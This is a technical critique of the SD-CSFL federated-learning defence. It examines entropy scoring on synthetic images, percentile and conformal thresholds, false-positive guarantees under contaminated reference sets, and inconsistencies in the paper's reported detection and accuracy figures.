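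The limit on false alarms holds even if the calibration images are unbalanced, for the same reason it doesn't require good images. But balance affects which honest clients get flagged. With a one-sided test and a calibration set of mostly cat images, most false alarms would fall on clients with no cat images. Using separate thresholds for different groups of clients is another way to address this unevenness.

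Even on a balanced calibration set, a client with data from fewer classes looks more suspicious. If a model has an entropy of 0.2 on each class it knows and 1.2 on each class it doesn't, a client with eight of the ten classes scores 0.40 and a client with two scores 1.00.

It also requires labels, which the entropy score alone does not. With synthetic images, the class named in the prompt can serve as the label, but the generated image may show something else. This risk is greater for 525 bird species, many of which look alike, than for classes like cats and trucks.

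The result depends on whether the server samples with replacement, which neither the paper nor the thesis specifies. If the server draws 1,000 times without replacement from the set above, it gets the original 900 cats and 100 trucks in a different order. With replacement, it draws about 500 trucks, so each of the 100 truck images appears five times on average. The repeats correct the proportions but add no information about trucks. A simpler method is to average the entropy within each class and then average the class means. This gives exactly 0.70 and uses every image once.

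A server that generates its own images can also make the same number for each class, as Morafah and colleagues did. The CIFAR-10 set can't be perfectly balanced, since 14,523 isn't divisible by ten. The bird set has 39 × 525 images, which suggests that it contains 39 of each species. If so, weighting the classes would not change their expected proportions.

Alharbi and colleagues tested balancing on CIFAR-10 with 40% of clients malicious, using the A3FL and F3BA backdoor attacks. On non-IID data with a = 0.9, the balanced set gave higher accuracy, lower attack success and steadier training than the unbalanced one. On IID data, they found no significant difference. This fits the example above, because when all clients have trained on every class, the same classes tend to be difficult for all their models, so changing the class weights moves all the scores together.

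The paper presents these results as curves of accuracy and attack success. It doesn't give false-positive or detection rates for the two sets, or the class counts of the unbalanced set. Balancing seems to help when clients' data are uneven, but we can't tell how much imbalance it corrected, or whether it helped by catching more attackers or keeping more honest clients.

Alharbi and colleagues attribute the benefit to the balanced set reflecting the true class distribution. This is correct for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are the same size, but it wouldn't be for the bird data, which they describe as substantially imbalanced. A set that matched the bird data would need more images of the common species, so the server would have to choose between matching the overall distribution and giving each class equal weight.

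### Does low similarity show privacy?

To check that the synthetic images don't expose private data, Alharbi and colleagues compared them with the real CIFAR-10 images on three measures. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and is 0 when they are independent. For reference, they also compared the full real dataset with 5,000 of its own images, 500 from each class.

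| Comparison | Cosine similarity | KL divergence | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images with real ones | 0.0032 | 0.4624 | 0.0050 |
| Real images with a subset of themselves | 0.5714 | 0.0586 | 0.9998 |

They also plotted the two sets with t-SNE, which draws complex data in two dimensions, and the real and synthetic images formed separate clusters.

These measurements show that the two sets differ a lot overall, but they are a poor test of privacy. A privacy leak usually concerns a particular image, and an average over the whole set would hardly change if one of the 14,523 synthetic images were an exact copy of a client's photograph. A better test would compare each synthetic image with the real image most similar to it and check whether any pair is suspiciously close. The reference comparison is also too easy, because a dataset naturally resembles part of itself. Comparing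 two separate samples of real photographs would have been more informative.

The way the images were made is much better evidence of privacy. The server generates them from text without using any client's data, so they can't reveal what a client holds unless the image generator was trained on the same pictures. This argument would be just as strong if the images looked exactly like typical CIFAR-10 photographs.

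The drawback of the low similarity is that the server judges clients on images unlike those they trained on. An honest model may be uncertain about such images, or confident and wrong, and either way its entropy is a weaker guide to how it behaves on its real task. Alharbi accepts in the thesis that detection could suffer if the synthetic images don't represent clients' data well. The appendix describes the pipeline as a way to align synthetic data with real-world variability, which is hard to reconcile with treating low measured similarity as a success.

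The server can protect privacy and still measure clients well by using new images of the same general kind as theirs, rather than copying particular images. If clients hold photographs of cats, for example, the server can use new photographs of other cats.

An operator can check whether the images are suitable by running the current global model on them before scoring any clients. The prompts supply the labels, so the server can compute accuracy as well as entropy. If the model does well on real test images but little better than chance on the synthetic ones, the entropy scores mostly reflect how models respond to unfamiliar images. The SD-CSFL papers don't report this accuracy.

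### How much accuracy synthetic images cost

Alharbi and colleagues also ran SD-CSFL on CIFAR-10 with real held-out images instead of synthetic ones. The real-image version was slightly more accurate under both the attacks on accuracy and the backdoor attacks, which they attribute to the closer match between the real images and the clients' data. They also write that the synthetic images improve the detection of malicious behaviour, but they don't report separate detection rates for the two versions, so the published results don't support that claim. They used only synthetic images for the birds, so any loss of accuracy from using them on this harder task is unknown.

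Morafah and colleagues independently compared real validation images with 10,000 images from an earlier version of Stable Diffusion. In each round, their server ranks the clients' models by accuracy on the validation images and averages only the best ones. It counts how often it leaves out each client, and after a number of rounds it permanently removes the clients it left out most often. The table gives the final accuracy when the affected clients had 80% of their labels corrupted. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes, and the non-IID data have a = 0.5.

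| Clients' data | No filtering | Real images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 42.18% | 59.14% | 58.80% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 34.59% | 48.34% | 47.93% |
| CIFAR-100, IID | 31.71% | 41.21% | 40.63% |
| CIFAR-100, non-IID | 31.35% | 37.02% | 36.37% |

They repeated the comparison with 50% of the labels corrupted. Across all eight settings, synthetic images lowered the accuracy by between 0.26 and 0.65 percentage points. This loss is small compared with the gain from filtering, which was at least 5 points in the four settings shown here, even with synthetic images. The loss was larger with 100 classes than with 10 in every matching pair of settings, possibly because it's harder to generate recognisable images of many classes. That would be a concern for a task with 525 species.

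These results are encouraging for synthetic images, but they transfer only partly to SD-CSFL. The clients in those experiments had bad labels and weren't trying to avoid detection. The server ranked them by accuracy, which directly penalises wrong answers, whereas entropy does not. Morafah and colleagues also started from a network already trained on other images, which probably made it better at recognising objects in an unfamiliar style. For CIFAR-10, SD-CSFL uses a small network with three convolutional layers, and the papers don't mention any earlier training, so its predictions on synthetic images may be less reliable.

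## Setting the threshold: honest reference scores or percentiles of the current round

Once the server has scored every client, it needs a cut-off. It can compare each score with scores from clients it already trusts, which gives the conformal limit on false alarms. Or it can compare all the scores in the round with one another, which requires no trusted clients. SD-CSFL uses the second method, and Alharbi and colleagues claim that the limit on false alarms still applies. This is true only when the detector catches a large enough share of the attackers.

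### Ranking against honest scores

The conformal test sets the threshold at the k-th largest of n reference scores, where k is, as before, the largest whole number not above α(n + 1). The server flags a client if its score is higher than this threshold. A one-sided test needs at least 1/α − 1 reference scores and a two-sided test needs at least 2/α − 1, which gives the minimums of 19 and 39 at the 5% level.

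More references don't always make the test more sensitive, because k has to be a whole number. Yang and Hong (2025), in *A New Approach to Detecting Insurance Fraud*, show that a conformal test's actual false-positive rate is α rounded down to a multiple of 1/(n + 1). A one-sided test at the 5% level flags 5% of honest clients on average with 19 references, but only 1/39, or 2.6%, with 38. The rate returns to 5% with 39 references, so an operator with 38 trusted clients would catch more attackers by adding a 39th.

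Small federations may have too few honest clients to set a threshold this way. When 40% of the 30 clients in the SD-CSFL experiments are malicious, 18 are honest. Even a server that knew which clients were honest couldn't run a one-sided test at the 5% level, because the lowest level 18 reference scores allow is 1/19, or 5.3%. For a two-sided test, the lowest level is 2/19, or 10.5%.

The 5% is also only an average over possible reference sets. If the scores are independent and continuous, the false-positive rate for a particular set follows a Beta distribution, a family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. Bates and colleagues give its parameters as k and n + 1 − k. Its mean is k/(n + 1) and its variance is

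k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2))

For n = 99 and α = 0.05, k is 5 and the distribution is Beta(5, 95). The variance is 475/1,010,000, so the standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points. The table shows how the spread shrinks as n grows.

| Reference scores | Average false-positive rate | Standard deviation | Chance that the rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 4.8 points | 13.5% |
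| 99 | 5% | 2.2 points | 2.5% |
| 999 | 5% | 0.7 points | practically zero |

An operator who wants more certainty that the p-values are valid for the reference set in use can choose a stricter threshold. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package for conformal tests, offers a correction based on work by Bates and colleagues. The operator picks a tolerated failure probability, such as 0.1, and the corrected p-values are then valid for that set with probability at least 0.9.

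That correction covers all levels at once. For a single fixed level, the Beta distribution gives a simpler answer. To be 90% sure that the false-positive rate is at most 5%, a server with 99 references needs k = 2 instead of 5, which flags 2% of honest clients on average. A server with fewer than 45 references can't get this assurance, because even with k = 1 the chance of exceeding 5% is 0.95ⁿ, which is then above 10%.

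### Where honest scores could come from

The most natural references are clients that the operator has vetted. Vetting is most realistic for institutions such as hospitals or banks, which can sign contracts and accept audits. But such federations usually have few members, as Alharbi notes in the thesis, so finding 39 vetted clients will often be impossible. Vetted clients may also differ systematically from the rest, as large teaching hospitals do from rural clinics, which would break exchangeability.

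The server could try to get more reference scores by reusing those from earlier rounds. Suppose it collects 100 scores from 20 trusted clients over five rounds. If each client's score hardly changes from round to round, these amount to only 20 different scores. A new honest client then scores higher than all 100 with probability about 1/21, so a test at the 1% level would flag nearly 5% of honest clients, even if the global model did not change between rounds.

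The server could also train the reference models itself, starting from the same global model as the clients and splitting its own data into one portion per reference model. A two-sided test at the 5% level would require 39 extra training runs per round. The portions would also have to be as uneven as the clients' data. If the server split its data evenly, its models would resemble one another more than honest clients' models do, and the threshold would be too strict.

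Taking reference scores only from clients that passed the filter in an earlier round makes the threshold too low. Suppose the server starts with 99 honest scores and throws out the highest ten. It has 89 left, so at the 5% level k is 4, and the new threshold is the fourth-largest remaining score, which was the 14th largest of the original 99. A new honest client's score exceeds it with probability 14/100, so the false-positive rate is 14% instead of the intended 5%.

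### The pooled percentile rule

SD-CSFL has no trusted reference scores, so it takes its thresholds from all clients' scores in the current round. Alharbi and colleagues define them as

τ_low = Q(δ/2) and τ_high = Q(1 − δ/2)

where Q(p) is the value below which a share p of the scores lies. The server keeps clients with scores between the two thresholds, including scores exactly equal to either, and flags the others. Alharbi and colleagues call δ the false-positive budget and set it to 0.60 in their main experiments. The server then keeps the clients between the 30th and 70th percentiles.

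Setting the thresholds at percentiles of the current round's scores has two practical advantages. The scores are comparable because all the clients started from the same global model, and the thresholds move with the scores as training progresses. However, apart from rounding and ties at a threshold, the rule always flags a share δ of the clients, even if none of them is malicious. With 30 clients and δ = 0.60, it flags the nine lowest and the nine highest scores and keeps the 12 in between.

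The table applies this to different groups of attackers. "Highest" means every attacker scores above every honest client, and "middle" means the attackers hold the 12 central ranks.

| Attackers and their scores | Honest clients flagged | Attackers flagged | Attackers among the 12 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 30 | none | 0 |
| 6, highest | 12 of 24 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| 12, highest | 9 of 18 | 9 of 12 | 3 |
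| 18, highest | 9 of 12 | 9 of 18 | 9 |
| 12, middle | 18 of 18 | 0 of 12 | 12 |

Without attackers, the rule discards 60% of honest clients in every round. With 12 high-scoring attackers, it lowers the malicious share of the average from 40% to 25%. Three attackers remain, even though the score separates the two groups perfectly, because the upper tail contains only nine clients. The rule also discards the nine clients with the lowest scores, all of them honest.

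With 18 high-scoring attackers, the filter raises the attackers' share from 60% of all clients to 75% of those the server keeps. It removes nine attackers from the upper tail and nine honest clients from the lower tail, and removing equal numbers from two groups increases the larger group's share. If all attackers score above all honest clients, the rule therefore lowers the attackers' share when they are a minority and raises it when they are a majority. In the last row, which is the worst case, the server averages only malicious models.

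The percentile rule is, in effect, a form of trimming. Statisticians often drop a fixed share of the highest and lowest values before averaging, so that a few extreme values can't distort the result. Trimming is a sensible precaution that works without identifying which values are wrong, but a dropped value is only weak evidence against the client that sent it.

### Do false positives stay within δ?

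Alharbi and colleagues describe δ as the maximum acceptable probability of rejecting an honest client in a round. They claim that conformal prediction guarantees this limit for any distribution of scores if the honest clients are approximately exchangeable.

We can check the claim by counting. Let D be the detection rate and F the false-positive rate. Attackers make up a share ε of the clients and honest clients a share 1 − ε, and the rule flags a share δ overall. So

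δ = εD + (1 − ε)F

and therefore

F = (δ − εD) / (1 − ε)

The false-positive rate F is at most δ exactly when the detection rate D is at least δ, meaning that the rule flags attackers at least as often as it flags clients in general. With δ at 60% and 12 high-scoring attackers, D is 75% and F is 50%, so the limit holds. With 18 attackers, D falls to 50% and F rises to 75%, which exceeds the limit even if the honest clients are exchangeable.

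If honest clients are exchangeable, each of them is equally likely to be flagged, but how many of them the server flags also depends on the attackers' scores. The usual conformal guarantee would require the attackers to be exchangeable with the honest clients too, and then the score would be useless for telling them apart.

*Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) makes a similar distinction for prediction sets. If some calibration data come from a different source, the guarantee covers new data from the same mixture but no longer covers clean data. For SD-CSFL, δ is therefore correct for a client drawn at random from everyone in the round, but not for an honest client.

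Setting D to zero gives a limit that always holds:

F ≤ min(1, δ / (1 − ε))

At δ = 0.60 the limit is 75% with 20% attackers and 100% with 40% or more. Attackers who hold the middle ranks reach these limits. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a similar result, that contamination raises the guaranteed error rate of conformal prediction from α to at most α/(1 − ε). That theorem requires independent data, whereas the counting argument here assumes nothing about how the scores arise.

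Setting D to 1 instead gives the lowest possible false-positive rate, which is (δ − ε)/(1 − ε) when δ is larger than ε. With δ = 0.60 and 40% attackers, this rate is 33%, so the server would reject a third of its honest clients in each round even with a perfect score. Alharbi and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 17% for this setting, which the rule as they state it can't produce.

Alharbi and colleagues report that scores for inner product manipulation often fall between the thresholds, so this attack could well push false positives above δ. For example, if 40% of clients are malicious and the rule flags only 30% of the malicious clients, the false-positive rate is (0.60 − 0.12)/0.60, or 80%.

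An operator could choose a smaller δ to protect honest clients. To keep false positives below 5% with up to 40% attackers, δ would have to be at most 0.05 × 0.60, or 0.03. But this is hard with 30 clients. If the software computes percentiles by interpolating between neighbouring scores, as is common, any δ above zero removes at least the highest and lowest scores (unless either is tied). If both belong to honest clients, the server loses two of the 18 honest clients, or 11%.

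### Do high-scoring attackers always exceed the threshold?

The attackers' own scores help set the upper threshold. So even if the "A Little Is Enough" attack did push entropy towards its maximum, the attackers wouldn't inevitably exceed that threshold, contrary to what Alharbi and colleagues claim.

Suppose 18 honest clients score around 0.5 and 12 attackers have distinct scores between 2.2 and 2.3. A threshold at the 70th percentile of these 30 scores lies between the 21st and 22nd lowest. Both belong to attackers, so the threshold is above 2.2 and the three lowest-scoring attackers pass.

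In general, if all attackers score above all honest clients, the upper tail can hold a share δ/2 of the clients. If the attackers' share is larger than this, the proportion of attackers who escape is

max(0, 1 − δ/(2ε))

as long as there are enough honest clients to fill the lower tail. At δ = 0.60, none escape when 20% of clients are malicious, a quarter escape at 40% and half escape at 60%. To catch them all, the server needs δ to be at least 2ε. With 40% attackers, δ would be 0.80, and the server would keep just six of the 30 clients and lose 12 of the 18 honest ones.

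An operator therefore has to guess the number of attackers before choosing δ. Attackers get through if the guess is too low, and the server discards honest clients' updates if it is too high. Alharbi acknowledges in the thesis that the percentiles require careful tuning and that the best setting may depend on the data and the attack. If the operator expects attackers to have high scores, the server could flag only the upper tail. With 12 high-scoring attackers among 30 clients, flagging the top 40% would catch them all without flagging any honest clients, but it would miss attackers with unusually low entropy.

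Ties can make the problem much worse. Attackers who follow the original version of "A Little Is Enough" all send the same values, so their models get identical scores. If ten or more of the 30 clients do this and score highest, the 70th percentile equals their shared score. SD-CSFL keeps clients whose score equals the threshold, so it keeps all of these attackers, whereas it would flag them all if there were only nine.

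This loophole is easy to close, for example by also flagging scores equal to the threshold. It may not have affected the experiments, because Alharbi's thesis assumes that attackers act independently, which makes exact ties unlikely. Still, it is a counterexample to the claim that attackers with very high entropy can't pass.

### The median and standard deviation

Alharbi and colleagues compare their percentiles with a rule that keeps scores within a set number of standard deviations of the median, calculated from all scores in the round. They test 1.5 and 0.5 standard deviations. If there are no attackers and the scores are normally distributed, the 1.5 limit flags about 13% of clients and the 0.5 limit about 62%, so the 0.5 limit is about as strict as SD-CSFL with δ = 0.60.

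Unlike the percentile rule, this one doesn't have to flag a fixed share of clients. If 18 honest clients all score 0.5 and 12 attackers all score 2.3, the median is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.90. With a constant of 1.5, the upper limit is 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.90 = 1.85, so the server flags all 12 attackers and no honest clients. The percentile rule does much worse on the same data, even if we give the attackers slightly different scores to avoid ties.

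A single extreme score can inflate the standard deviation, so one attacker can raise the upper limit enough for the others to pass, although it gets flagged itself. Suppose the 18 honest clients still score 0.5, but 11 attackers now score 0.7 and the twelfth scores 2.3. The standard deviation is 0.33 and the upper limit is 0.99, so the server flags only the twelfth attacker and keeps the other 11. Without the twelfth attacker, the standard deviation would be 0.10 and the limit 0.65, and the server would flag the other 11.

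Percentiles resist this trick because they depend only on the order of the scores. Moving the highest score from 0.8 to 2.3 leaves the 70th percentile unchanged. Alharbi and colleagues are right that this makes their rule less sensitive to skewed or heavy-tailed scores, but they compare it with a rule based on the standard deviation, which extreme scores easily distort. A fairer test would have used the median absolute deviation, a common alternative that a few extreme scores barely affect because it is the median distance of the scores from their median.

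Thresholds based on the median or percentiles of the current round fail when a majority of clients are malicious and have matching scores. If 18 attackers score 2.3 and 12 honest clients score 0.5, the median is 2.3 and the median rule flags every honest client. A threshold computed from a separate reference set avoids this problem because it stays the same however many attackers join the round.

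### Reference sets that contain attackers

The pooled rule is closely related to the conformal test. If we rank each client's score against those of the other 29 clients, the nine highest get p-values of at most 9/30, or 0.30, which is δ/2. SD-CSFL's upper tail is therefore a conformal test at the 30% level that uses all the other clients in the round, including attackers, as references. The lower tail is the same test applied to the lowest scores.

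Trusted reference sets may also contain a few attackers by mistake, and the effect depends on their scores. Suppose a server has 99 references, and ten of them are attackers who score higher than every honest client. At the 5% level, the server flags a new client only if its score ranks in the top five of the 100 scores, counting its own. A new honest client has at least ten scores above it, so the server never flags it. A new attacker of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere in the top 11, so the server flags it with probability 5/11, or about 45%, whereas with clean references it would flag this attacker every time.

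A high-scoring attacker can escape detection only if other attackers already fill the top five places. With four high-scoring attackers among the 99, a fifth still ranks in the top five, so the server always flags it. The false-positive rate for honest clients is then 1/96, or about 1%, which is again below the bound that the test guarantees.

*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) proves a general version of this for particle physics, where traces of an unknown particle can contaminate the data that physicists use as background. The proof pairs each contaminated reference set with a clean one. Replacing a clean score with a higher one cannot reduce the number of reference scores above the score being tested, so it cannot lower the p-value. The test becomes less sensitive, but its limit on false alarms still holds.

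Low-scoring attackers have the opposite effect. If the ten attackers score below every honest client, the five highest scores all come from the 89 honest references and the new honest client. The new client's chance of being flagged is then 5/90, or 5.6%. The increase is small because only about 10% of the references are bad.

A two-sided test suffers from both effects at once, because high-scoring attackers fill the upper tail and leave the lower tail to honest clients. This is why the test flags so many honest clients under the pooled rule. When 12 of 30 clients are high-scoring attackers, no honest client falls in the upper tail, but nine of the 18 honest clients (50%) fall in a lower tail that nominally takes 30%.

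Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, express the effect in a formula. Suppose the reference set has n₀ honest scores and n₁ from attackers, and let c be the expected share of these attackers who score at or below the threshold. The false-positive rate is then at most

α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − c)

If c is less than 1 − α, the bound is below α and honest clients are flagged less often than intended. If all the attackers in the reference set have low scores, c is 1 and the bound is α(n + 1)/(n₀ + 1), which gives the 5.6% above. Bashari and colleagues argue that c is usually small enough in practice if the score is reasonably accurate and the outliers are not adversarial. The second condition is a problem in federated learning, where the outliers come from attackers trying to evade the detector.

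### Cleaning the reference set

Bashari and colleagues also compared ways of removing outliers from a reference set. In one group of experiments, the normal examples were CIFAR-10 images and the outliers came from six other image collections. The table shows the averages at a target false-positive rate of 1% when outliers made up 5% of the reference set. Detection is given relative to detection with the uncleaned set.

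| How the reference set was prepared | False-positive rate | Relative detection |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| All outliers removed (an ideal case) | 0.9% | 1.96 |
| Highest 5% of scores removed | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Top 50 scores inspected, outliers removed | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| 50 random examples inspected, only normal ones used | 0% | 0 |

A small amount of contamination in the reference set cut detection roughly in half. Removing the highest reference scores without checking them caught the most outliers, but at more than three times the intended false-positive rate. A server introduces the same bias when it takes its reference scores from clients that passed an earlier filter. A reference set of fifty random examples was too small to catch anything, because the smallest possible p-value was 1/51, or about 2%.

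Label-Trim, the most successful practical method, inspects the highest-scoring references and removes only the confirmed outliers, so the server keeps the unusual but normal examples it needs to set a fair threshold. In the example with 99 references and ten high-scoring attackers, inspecting the top five would leave 94 references, five of them attackers. At the 5% level, k would then be 4, and the server would flag a new attacker with probability 4/6, or 67%, up from 45%. Inspecting the top ten would remove all the attackers and restore full detection.

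Bashari and colleagues prove that the false-positive rate stays near or below α when the number of inspections is at most α(n + 1), which is five in this example. In their experiments, the rate also stayed within the target with more inspections. But inspecting a client is much harder than inspecting an image. Someone would have to audit the client or repeat its training under supervision, which may be possible for five hospitals but hardly for five anonymous phones.

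Removing contaminated references without inspecting them depends on how well the score separates them from clean ones. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) finds that more aggressive trimming can help when the separation is clear. When the separation is weak, trimming removes mostly clean references, which distorts the threshold and leaves most of the contamination in place. Entropy may separate badly damaged models well enough for trimming to work, but probably not models altered by inner product manipulation.

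Some researchers assume that an adversary chooses the contamination. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) considers an attacker who can alter a limited number of calibration examples to move the threshold as far as possible, and responds with more conservative prediction sets. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) also lets the attacker add and delete examples, in both the training and calibration data. Both methods construct prediction sets for single inputs, so a server can't apply them directly to client scores.

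Suppose a one-sided test flags a client whose score ranks in the top k when pooled with n reference scores, and at most b of the references are malicious. The server then flags an honest client with probability at most k/(n − b + 1), whatever the malicious references score, because an honest client in the top k overall is also in the top k among the honest scores. If k is at least b + 1, the server always flags a client that scores above every honest reference, because at most b references can match or exceed its score.

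The lowest false-positive limit that still guarantees this detection is therefore (b + 1)/(n − b + 1). With 99 references, this limit is 4.1% if up to three are malicious, so a 5% test can tolerate three. If up to four are malicious, the limit is 5.2%, which is just too high for that test. It rises to 26% for up to 20 malicious references and 68% for up to 40.

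## What the experiments on SD-CSFL show

Alharbi and colleagues report that SD-CSFL keeps accuracy higher and backdoors weaker than the other defences they tested. These comparisons, which cover several attacks and two very different datasets, are the best evidence that the method is useful. The reported detection and false-positive rates are less reliable because the percentile rule described in the paper can't produce them.

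### The set-up

Every experiment simulates 30 clients, of which 6, 12 or 18 (20%, 40% or 60%) are malicious. Each experiment divides either the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 or 84,635 photographs of birds among the clients. On average, a client holds about 1,670 CIFAR-10 images or 2,820 bird photographs, which is only about five photographs per species. The clients train a small network on CIFAR-10. For the birds, they fine-tune part of ResNet50, a much larger network already trained on other images.

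The main experiments use moderately uneven data (a = 0.9), and the harder ones use a = 0.5. Every comparison includes plain averaging, but not every attack or rival defence appears in every setting.

| Data | Attacks | Rival defences |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, a = 0.9 | all five | all ten |
| Birds, a = 0.9 | all except CerP | six |
| CIFAR-10, a = 0.5 | "A Little Is Enough", A3FL | five |
| CIFAR-10, IID | "A Little Is Enough", A3FL, F3BA | six |

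Four of the ten competing methods change how the server combines updates. One takes the median of each parameter, and Multi-Krum keeps the models that lie closest to their neighbours. Centered clipping limits how far an update can pull the average, and RLR adjusts each parameter's learning rate based on how well the clients agree on its direction. FLAME and RFCL sort the clients' models into clusters. The remaining four, RKD, FedRAD, FedDF and FedBE, use knowledge distillation, which trains one model to imitate the predictions of several others. RFCL and RKD come from the same research group as SD-CSFL.

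Some of these baselines are easy to beat. FedDF and FedBE are designed to handle uneven data and have no particular protection against attackers. Alharbi and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy of their Krum baseline to its choice of a single model. Multi-Krum normally averages several models, so they may have run the weaker original version. The comparison also leaves out Sageflow, the earlier defence that uses the same entropy score, so we can't tell how much the synthetic images and the percentile rule add to entropy scoring.

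The attackers may also be weaker than those in the original attack papers. In the thesis, Alharbi assumes that malicious clients act independently and don't know the honest clients' updates. This weakens CerP, which relies on collusion, and "A Little Is Enough", in which each attacker then has to estimate the spread of updates from its own data alone. The paper and its appendix also don't give the strength of either attack on accuracy, and a weak attack does little damage whatever the defence.

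Alharbi and colleagues ran each experiment five times and plotted the mean with a band of one standard deviation on either side. They don't say what changed between runs. If each run used the same division of images among clients, the bands don't show how much the results depend on that division. They call the results statistically significant but don't name a test.

### Accuracy and attack success

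Main-task accuracy is the share of clean test images that the global model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of test images with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. A good defence against backdoors needs both high accuracy and low attack success, since a ruined model can also have low attack success. For example, a model that labels every image "frog" has an attack success rate of zero if the attacker's chosen class is "cat". Alharbi notes this problem when testing RKD, where some rival methods collapsed on extremely uneven data and so appeared to resist the backdoor.

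Neither measure shows how many honest clients the server rejects. If the remaining clients have similar data, the server can discard many honest models and still train an accurate global model.

Alharbi and colleagues report that, on both datasets at a = 0.9, SD-CSFL was more accurate than the alternatives under the two attacks on accuracy. It also had higher accuracy and lower attack success under the backdoor attacks. They publish these results as curves, over 100 rounds for CIFAR-10 and 50 for the bird dataset, with no table of final values, so the ranking of the methods is easier to establish than the exact margins between them.

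A variant of SD-CSFL sends flagged clients a slightly noisy copy of the global model instead of nothing. On CIFAR-10, its performance fluctuated more from round to round, and the attack success rate rose slightly in some cases.

Alharbi and colleagues report low attack success for F3BA and CerP even with 60% attackers, which is surprising because they also report that backdoored models have higher entropy than honest ones. If all 18 attackers score above every honest client, the percentile rule raises their share of the average from 60% to 75%, which should make the backdoor stronger. The rule can reject all 18 only if nine of them have the lowest scores in the round and nine have the highest.

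The appendix gives approximate figures for A3FL on CIFAR-10 at a = 0.5:

| Malicious clients | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 0.6 | below 0.2 |
| 40% | above 0.5 | up to 0.4 |
| 60% | above 0.4 | peaks at about 0.6 |

Alharbi and colleagues describe this as strong resilience and say that SD-CSFL outperformed the existing defences in these runs, but its protection is weak in absolute terms when attackers are common. With 60% attackers, the trigger worked on more than half of the images at its peak, and the model misclassified up to six in ten clean images. It's also hard to tell why accuracy was low, because the only run without attackers used a = 0.9. This leaves no baseline for separating the attack's damage from the effects of more uneven data.

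These harder runs don't include RKD, although it is the group's own backdoor defence and the thesis tests it against A3FL on even more uneven data (a = 0.3). SD-CSFL may well be better than RKD in this setting, but the published comparison doesn't show it.

### The 35% and 80% claims

According to the paper's abstract, SD-CSFL is up to 35% better than "other defenses" at detecting gradient manipulation and cuts the success rate of backdoors by 80% compared with them. Alharbi and colleagues use "gradient manipulation" to mean the two attacks on accuracy. They don't say which defence, which attack or what share of attackers either number is based on.

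The 35% figure is especially hard to check because the paper reports no detection rates for the ten rival defences. In the thesis, Alharbi describes the same 35% as a gain in accuracy, which is more plausible because the experiments compared the defences on accuracy. But it is still unclear whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. Starting from an accuracy of 40%, the first would mean a rise to 54% and the second a rise to 75%.

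The 80% reduction can't apply to all the experiments. An attack success rate can't exceed 1, so a peak of 0.4 is at most a 60% reduction from any rival defence's rate, and a peak of 0.6 is at most a 40% reduction. Among the A3FL runs at a = 0.5, only the one with 20% attackers could have reached an 80% reduction. Alharbi also credits RKD with an 85% reduction in backdoor success. The 80% and 85% figures come from different comparisons, so they don't show that either defence is better.

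The thesis's closing chapter reports an "80% detection accuracy" for SD-CSFL, the third use of similar numbers. The figure may be a slip for the reduction in backdoor success. None of these figures is a good basis for predicting the method's performance in a new deployment.

### Detection rates for three values of δ

Alharbi and colleagues tested three values of the false-positive budget δ on CIFAR-10 with 40% attackers. In the table, FPR means false-positive rate.

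| δ | FPR, a = 0.9 | Detection, a = 0.9 | F1, a = 0.9 | FPR, a = 0.5 | Detection, a = 0.5 | F1, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8% | 75% | 0.80 | 11% | 56% | 0.65 |
| 0.60 | 17% | 100% | 0.89 | 20% | 100% | 0.87 |
| 0.75 | 27% | 100% | 0.83 | 31% | 100% | 0.81 |

At δ = 0.60, SD-CSFL catches every attacker at both levels of skew and has the highest F1, so this value is the obvious choice on these figures. All the other experiments use it. The F1 values agree with the two rates when 40% of clients are malicious, so the table is at least internally consistent.

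The table doesn't state which attack the detection rates refer to. This matters because a rate of 100% would be remarkable for inner product manipulation, whose scores often fall inside the accepted band.

The A3FL results are also hard to reconcile with 100% detection. With 40% attackers and a = 0.5, the attack success rate reached 0.4. If the server had rejected all 12 attackers in every round, the global model would have learned only from honest clients. An optimised trigger can sometimes fool even a clean model, but a simpler explanation is that the server accepted some attackers' updates in some rounds, or that the table describes a different attack. Missing attackers in a few rounds could do lasting damage, because A3FL's triggers are designed to survive further training.

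### Checking the table against the rule

These rates don't match the percentile rule. If all 30 clients have different scores, the rule flags 8 of them at δ = 0.25, 18 at δ = 0.60 and 22 at δ = 0.75, however well the score works. The reported rates give different totals. For example, at δ = 0.25, 75% of the 12 attackers is 9 and 8% of the 18 honest clients is 1.4, which makes 10.4 flagged clients instead of 8. The numbers in the next table are calculated from the published rates and the rule, and none of them appears in the paper.

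| δ | Flagged under the rule | Flagged according to the rates, a = 0.9 | Flagged according to the rates, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| 0.60 | 18 | 15.1 | 15.6 |
| 0.75 | 22 | 16.9 | 17.6 |

At δ = 0.25, the rule can't catch nine attackers because it flags only eight clients. At δ = 0.60, catching all 12 attackers means rejecting six honest clients, which gives the 33% false-positive rate calculated earlier. F1 is then 0.80 instead of 0.89. At δ = 0.75, the rule has to reject at least ten honest clients, for a false-positive rate of 56% and an F1 of 0.71.

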